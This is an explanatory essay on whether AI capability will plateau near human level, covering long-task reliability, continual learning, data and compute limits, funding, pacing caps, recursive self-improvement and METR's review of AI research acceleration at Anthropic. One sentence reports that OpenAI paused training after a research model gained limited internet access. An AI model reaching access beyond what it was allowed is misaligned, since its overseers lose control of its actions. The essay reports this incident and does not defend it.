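Small error rates add up on long tasks, just as they do in a long proof. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) describe an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes all six 53% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 26%. They largely blame websites that shuffle results or show outdated stock, and they favour making commercial platforms more predictable. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms.

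These figures assume that the agent never retries. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, with the same 90% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% and the whole task succeeds 94% of the time. Noticing a failure is often the hard part of open-ended work, so Schulman's point about weak self-checking matters here.

Late results are a different problem. A new business, a lawsuit or an election campaign produces one result after months or years. In his June essay, Patel points out that nobody can rerun a campaign thousands of times with small changes to learn which decision won it. He also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short stretches of text may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks won't fully prepare a model for long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too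 much into it.

METR's time horizons have grown to about a work week, which is evidence that task length alone isn't a fixed barrier. But software tasks give feedback along the way, since a program can be run and tested every few minutes. An election campaign has opinion polls, which are much less reliable. Developers could break such work into shorter parts and score each part, but they would face the same evaluation problem, because someone has to know which early signs predict success.

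### Learning on the job

People deal with unfamiliar work partly by learning while they do it. Most employees are of little use in their first weeks and improve over months. A model with fixed weights can retain what it learns during a task only in its working memory and its notes.

Patel describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for several paragraphs, then became good once it had seen his corrections. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the fault is in how Patel uses the tools, and that far more effort could go into preparing them. Notes and examples of someone's style do help, but Patel doubts they can replace practice. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner leave written advice for the next.

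A language model needs a lot of storage to keep the full record of a job in working memory. It processes text in tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than a word. According to Patel, one version of Meta's Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, so a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes. Its weights take up only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, so training compresses text about 35 million times more than working memory does. Newer designs reduce this gap but don't remove it.

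The obvious alternative is to keep training the model's weights, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) taught a model new facts in three ways and then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer.

| How the model learned new facts | Fall in its score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 89% |
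| Adjusting a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Adjusting only the memory entries most specific to the new facts | 11% |

The model learned just as much with the third method as with the others, so learning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. But the facts were short and simple, and very different from the working habits of an office.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) let a model write its own study notes about a passage and then train on them. The model learned which notes helped through reinforcement learning. It answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage again, against 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. It also forgot some earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

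Another approach, self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model, only one of which has the record of a long session in its working memory. Training adjusts the other copy to respond as the first would, which moves the lessons of the session into its weights. The method needs no outside score, so it could work on open-ended tasks. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026), models trained with a version of this method learned several skills in sequence and forgot much less than models trained the ordinary way. But if the first copy drew the wrong lesson from the session, the second would learn that too.

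Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up and absorb what it learned. Experiments so far support parts of this scenario, but none shows a model steadily improving at a varied job over six months.

### How many examples AI needs

Learning on the job would be easier if models needed fewer examples. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps more than a million times.

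Some of the gap may exist because the comparison leaves out how evolution prepared the brain before birth and what children learn from sight, touch and movement. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a modern model. He estimates that sensory experience is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would make the gap much smaller, but notes that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others.

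A larger network also needs fewer examples, and the brain has many more connections than current models have weights. Patel tests this explanation with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large with the same total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, and Patel gives a rounder figure of ten.

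If the formula holds so far outside the range where researchers tested it, size alone therefore can't explain a gap of thousands. But the formula describes one way of training, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient method, and the human brain is evidence that one exists.

The gap matters less where many people do similar work, because a company can train a model on millions of accounting problems and spread the cost over billions of uses. The gap matters more for a new drug or an unusual court case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI's skill with transformers depends on the large amount people have written about them, and that no comparable body of writing will exist for methods AI has just invented. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

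A model can still learn quickly within a session after its training ends, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 show. The best models were trained extremely inefficiently, yet they could learn simple new games about as quickly as people do. If models become able to learn messier work as quickly, the remaining difficulty will be getting them to retain what they learn after the session ends.

### Concepts nobody has formed

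Even an efficient learner might be limited to ideas people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier". Current models learned concepts such as force and cause from human writing, after people had extracted them from the physical world over centuries of observation and experiment. Alexander Lerchner, who proposed the barrier, argues that computation can't discover such basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world.

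The main support is a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on just as much text, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. Patel proposes almost the same test, with a cutoff of 1700, as a measure of AI progress.

If a model given only the knowledge of 1700 failed to reach general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret, because no scientist of 1700 could have reached it alone either. The theory depended on two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements by many people, so a fair test would let the model run experiments and argue with colleagues.

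There is some direct evidence that machines form concepts of their own. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2025) searched inside AlphaZero for patterns useful in its play but missing from human games. Four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these patterns, and then found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also seems to go beyond rearranging known ideas.

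But chess and mathematics come with their rules and symbols already defined. The barrier lies in an earlier step, deciding which features of the world deserve a symbol. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous open problems without that ability. Both can be right, because solving a problem is a different skill from deciding which problem is worth solving, and only the first can be checked.

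If the barrier is real, AI would need to form ideas from raw observations and test them in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues expect progress would then depend on the speed of experiments. They think large groups of AI systems might still far exceed human organisations, even if each system stayed near human level.

### A disputed discovery in biology

AI's contribution to open-ended science can be hard to measure, as a case from September 2026 shows. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced that its agents had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, first drew attention as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, so finding something similar could matter a great deal.

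About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026). They looked for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes one agent spotting the repeats by eye. People did all the laboratory work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

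Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the same enzymes with a team in Copenhagen for four years, disputed the account. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that the team had shared its unpublished research with Claude while using it as an assistant. Anthropic said that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biologists couldn't read them. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

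If the agents found the system independently, that would be impressive evidence of skill at open-ended work, because they took less than a day to reach a result that specialists had thought worth years of study. If Anthropic's scientists chose the enzymes, databases and features to look for, the agents did something closer to a very large search. "High-level direction" could describe either case, and choosing where to look may be the most valuable part of such a discovery.

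Publishing the agents' instructions and working records would help outsiders tell the two apart, but it would not show how good the agents' judgement was in picking this system from thousands. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so the system may be as useful as CRISPR or merely odd.

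## How long compute, data and algorithms can keep improving

Developers improve AI with more computation, better data and better algorithms (the methods for building and training models). A shortage of any of these could make progress level off while AI was still worse than people at much of their work, but only if the shortage came early enough or was somehow linked to human ability.

### Effective compute

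"Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new method that trains an equally good model with a third of the computation helps a developer as much as tripling the number of chips.

Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

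1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, because few models from different years have taken the same tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on a single scale so that they can be compared across years. They estimate, according to Genewein and colleagues, that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold rather than threefold, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year.

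The lower estimate gives an idea of what would happen if some of the trends stopped:

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 5.2 years |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 17 years |

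No single failure stops progress, but the table is too optimistic because the trends depend on each other. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, these gains would shrink.

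Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Halving research compute would then slow progress by about 27%, even with the same researchers.

### Which ingredient has mattered most

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023, found that added computation had contributed more than better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has instead dominated in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

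Outside estimates put GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much, whereas growth of 3.75 times a year would have meant more than 50 times as much. The largest may have used more, according to a guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, which notes that the claim covers only most of the year's Claude models.

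The two accounts can both be right, since they cover different periods. If Kaplan's account is typical of the industry, a chip shortage would still hurt progress, but less than the history of the 2010s suggests. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Scaling laws

To relate computation to results, researchers fit a curve to past training runs and call it a scaling law:

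loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate. The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable.

Suppose b is 0.05, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues found for language models in 2020. Ten times the computation then multiplies the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes about six years.

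The floor on prediction error does not stop models at human level. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although models could do very few human jobs at the time.

Scaling laws describe patterns in past results, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions sometimes break down. The laws also don't predict how a given fall in loss will affect a model's abilities.

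### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Imagine a mathematical solution of 1,000 tokens in which a single token depends on the key idea. If training raises the model's probability of choosing that token from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by:

ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

That change would hardly show on a graph, even though the model has gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Loss can also fall because a model gets better at guessing names, dates or punctuation, which may not help with any task people care about.

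Ability can rise without any fall in loss, too, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Anthropic published for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

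GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest prediction loss of the four models but still scored below both reasoning models. It beat GPT-4o, the other non-reasoning model, by 10 points, so better prediction seems to help when the later training is similar.

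*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on material from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

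Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden fall in loss after GPT-5.2 is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited, but Mowshowitz thinks the fall is probably real. Either way, loss was flat in 2025 while the models improved a great deal.

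The boost from reinforcement learning could still prove temporary. While it takes up 1% of training computation, a developer can expand it fiftyfold by raising its share to 50%. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training computation. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast a slowdown for this reason. METR's time horizons showed no sign of one in November, even though the later stages of training by then used more computation than pretraining.

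Broader measures don't show a slowdown either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

### Running out of human text

Larger training runs need more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study implies that data should grow roughly with the square root of computation, so a hundred times the computation needs about ten times the text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They put the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, and some leading models may already train on a large part of it.

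Developers can get more out of the available text by reusing it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times and learn almost as much as it would from fresh text. Images, audio and video provide more training data, though it isn't clear how much a model learns from them about law or chemistry.

Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train the next. If they train on it carelessly, rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear and mistakes build up from one model to the next. They can avoid much of this by keeping only good examples, such as proofs that pass a checker or programs that run. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether the problem will persist in more capable models, which might produce better data by searching for solutions and running simulations.

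The pretraining study by Patel and Princeton student Jerry Han suggests that data quality can partly replace quantity, since public datasets improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Developers can keep making such improvements after they have collected all the useful text on the web.

However, Patel and Han may have underestimated the importance of network design when they found that data mattered more. Patel says they spent at most about $100,000 on chips, which buys very roughly a thousandth of the computation in a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Designs like those Davidson describes, which help mainly in large runs, would show little benefit in such a small experiment. AI companies' private datasets may also have improved in other ways.

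A shortage of text might hold AI near human level, because text records what people know. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from automatic checks of their answers. A model learning to negotiate or to teach children could absorb everything people have written on the subject and then have no better examples to learn from. It might combine the skills of many people and do somewhat better than any of them, but further gains would depend on practice with real people or a good way of scoring its attempts. The data shortage is therefore stronger evidence that AI's abilities will stay uneven across domains than that they will level off in all of them.

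### Chips and electricity

Current growth in computation can't last very long on existing power grids. If chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper, electricity use will grow as fast as spending, by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a company that uses one gigawatt today would need almost 100 gigawatts in five years, about a fifth of average electricity consumption in the United States. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories also take years to build, so even a company with enough money may have to wait.

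AI companies can get round this by building their own power stations or spreading a training run across several sites. More efficient algorithms also reduce the need for chips and electricity.

Electricity probably didn't limit the size of the Claude runs Kaplan describes. A one-gigawatt data centre might hold half a million chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. The final training of such models can therefore account for only a small part of the data centres companies are building, and experiments and everyday use need far more.

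If power did run short, training would stall, and AI's ability could by then be below human level or well above it. A shortage might also limit the effects of AI without limiting its ability, if companies had a superhuman system but only enough power to run it for a few customers.

### Money

Investors may stop funding the AI build-out before engineers run out of ways to improve the technology. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it isn't a yearly budget. But Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough to pay for what they are building.

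Growth in spending may already have slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that they plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. Spending would then grow by up to 1.8 times, compared with 2.5 times in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, although these totals include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI.

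Growth of 2.5 times a year couldn't continue for long. Four more years of it would raise $740 billion to about $29 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States.

Spending can also fall. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) compares AI with the Apollo programme. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. It then halved within five years and never recovered. Nobody walked on the Moon for five decades after 1972, though an observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have predicted bases there.

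Moon landings earned no money, which weakens the comparison, as Carlini partly acknowledges. Companies already pay for AI, and workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year, so a system that could do even a tenth of their work would justify enormous investment.

A collapse in funding is therefore more likely while AI is still below human ability than after AI has passed it. If models remain too unreliable to replace much paid work, investors could stop funding larger ones, and models might then stay unreliable for a long time. But existing methods would survive a collapse, the remaining researchers could keep working, and cheaper hardware would eventually make the same results possible on smaller budgets.

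### Research that gets harder

Researchers usually try the easiest promising ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

The same could happen with algorithms. Suppose the first threefold gain in efficiency takes a year, and each later one takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If research effort also grows 1.5-fold each year, a gain still arrives every year. If effort stays constant, the tenth gain alone takes about 38 years.

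A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some evidence of this pattern. Early record-breakers found the largest savings, and later ones have relied more on fine adjustments. But new records kept coming at a fairly steady rate, and a contest with a small, fixed model can't test ideas that work only at larger scale.

Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements. One failed idea is unlikely to stop such progress abruptly. But it depends on a growing research effort, and human researchers take a long time to train. AI could supply the extra effort by taking over part of the research, at least while there are enough chips for its experiments.

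Carlini expects some fundamental obstacle to rapid progress but has "no earthly idea" what it will be. The supposed limits of language models have mostly been assumptions, unlike the physical limits that stop a hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon. He suggests that sceptics name in advance the achievement that would change their minds. In March 2025 he cited GPT-4.5 as evidence of a slowdown, because he thought it only slightly better than GPT-4, and he wondered whether reinforcement learning was a trick that would work only once. Progress since then has been much faster than that evidence suggested.

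Harder research would slow AI progress whether AI was below or above human ability. The slowdown would be tied to human ability only if the remaining ideas were too difficult for people to find and AI couldn't find them either.

### Stopping on purpose

Governments and companies could also cause a plateau deliberately. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At 11-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by only about 10% in two weeks, so these pauses barely affected the trend, but they showed that a leading company will interrupt its own work when it sees a specific danger.

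Pachocki wants developers to go further and adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees problems with using it to set a cap. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap might push companies towards more of that training, which could be riskier. Developers could also change the measured loss without changing a model's ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

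Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but they warn that companies would keep inventing better algorithms during the cap. If the usual trends continued through a one-year cap, a company could have 11 times as much effective compute ready on the day it ended. The plateau might then be followed by a jump that made up most of the delayed progress. To prevent this, Larsen and colleagues would also limit algorithmic research.

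Efficient training makes limits harder to enforce. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large groups of chips, but backslashN worries that training runs below 10²⁶ operations could soon be dangerous and still small enough to escape notice.

Legal limits on AI progress are at an early stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but proposes laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

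People could choose to stop AI at human level. Lawmakers could, for example, forbid companies to train systems that outperform experts across most fields. Neither Pachocki's proposal nor the SAFE AI Act sets the limit at that level. Such a rule would need an agreed test of human-level ability, and it would have to bind every country and company able to train a system beyond that level.

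## Whether AI that does AI research would carry progress past human level

As the easy ideas run out, AI companies need more and more research effort to keep up their pace. If AI systems can do the research, that effort no longer depends on how quickly universities train people, and it could grow each time the systems improve.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, though writers use the term for anything from AI that helps with its own development to AI that needs no people at all. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer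 a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress keeps speeding up even if an AI company adds no more human researchers or chips.

### How the loop works

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, and they discover how to get the same performance from half the computation. The same chips can now run 20,000 of these researchers, or fewer but better ones. If this stronger team finds the next improvement in less time than the original team took to find the first, progress has sped up.

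But Good was too confident in writing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the next improvement may be harder to find. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if the problems got harder faster than its AI workforce grew.

One number, r, describes this balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. The condition for acceleration then follows in three steps:

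1. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying total research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

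| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |

If r is 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years. No real system can do that, so something the formula omits, such as a physical limit, must eventually slow the loop.

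### Estimates of r

When research effort grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, so r is ln(3) / ln(3), or 1, which is exactly the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures for how fast algorithms improve, and each gives a different r if research effort triples every year:

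| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Companies don't publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI that does research, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures suggest. r may also change as AI takes over different kinds of research, so nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below 1.

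### When chips are scarce

This calculation assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles the amount of research. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and AI researchers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

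In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's progress, doubling the research workforce without adding chips raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, that is 1.22 times as long, so a loop that would otherwise speed up slows down. It would speed up only if r were above about 1.8.

The limit is stricter if labour can't replace chips at all beyond a certain point. Suppose research effort follows this formula, with labour and chips both starting at 1:

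effort = 2 / (1/labour + 1/chips)

Ten times the labour then raises effort only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour could at most double it. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace chips in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that software could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, because algorithms improved quickly while companies were also getting far more computation for experiments each year. We can't tell from that record how much researchers would have achieved without the extra chips.

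One reply is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods. More efficient training also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less when an idea has to be tested near full size, because companies want their full-size models to keep getting bigger. Companies can also spend revenue from better AI on more chips. That would keep the loop going, but only as fast as factories and power stations can be built.

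Researchers could also get around the shortage by choosing experiments better. Halving the number of experiments needed to reach a result helps as much as doubling the number of chips.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the investigation from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

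METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On its main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

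METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for such work. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of material that it says had several plausible interpretations.

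A dispute over an earlier figure shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a threshold.

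Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

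METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, so this doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without them. Cotra's extrapolation in effect assumes that r stays high enough and that chips don't become the bottleneck.

### What agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff hand to AI agents. In October 2026, agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

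In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. That code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of automatic checks can't be the whole reason they failed. Fitting a change into a large, complicated system may be harder for agents than the benchmarks suggest.

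Researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the progress. The 46% figure excludes longer tasks and work that nobody tried to delegate, so it is not the share of research that AI can do. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still need their usual time for the other 54%, and research would go less than twice as fast.

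Anthropic has reported a different measure, the amount of code its staff add to its software. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this makes the company's researchers more than twice as productive under several standard economic models. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

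Patel cites another Anthropic figure, that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. So Anthropic's staff now let AI direct some research as well as carry out instructions, though the figure doesn't measure how well AI directs it.

### Choosing experiments

"Research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments, matters most when chips are scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability separately from programming ability.

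The study had eight research tasks, on topics such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposed an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every trial, wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single chip and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts, who worked under the same limits with the same AI programmer.

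If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it had doubled every 14 months.

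The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models were improving much more slowly at going beyond a good result than at reaching one quickly.

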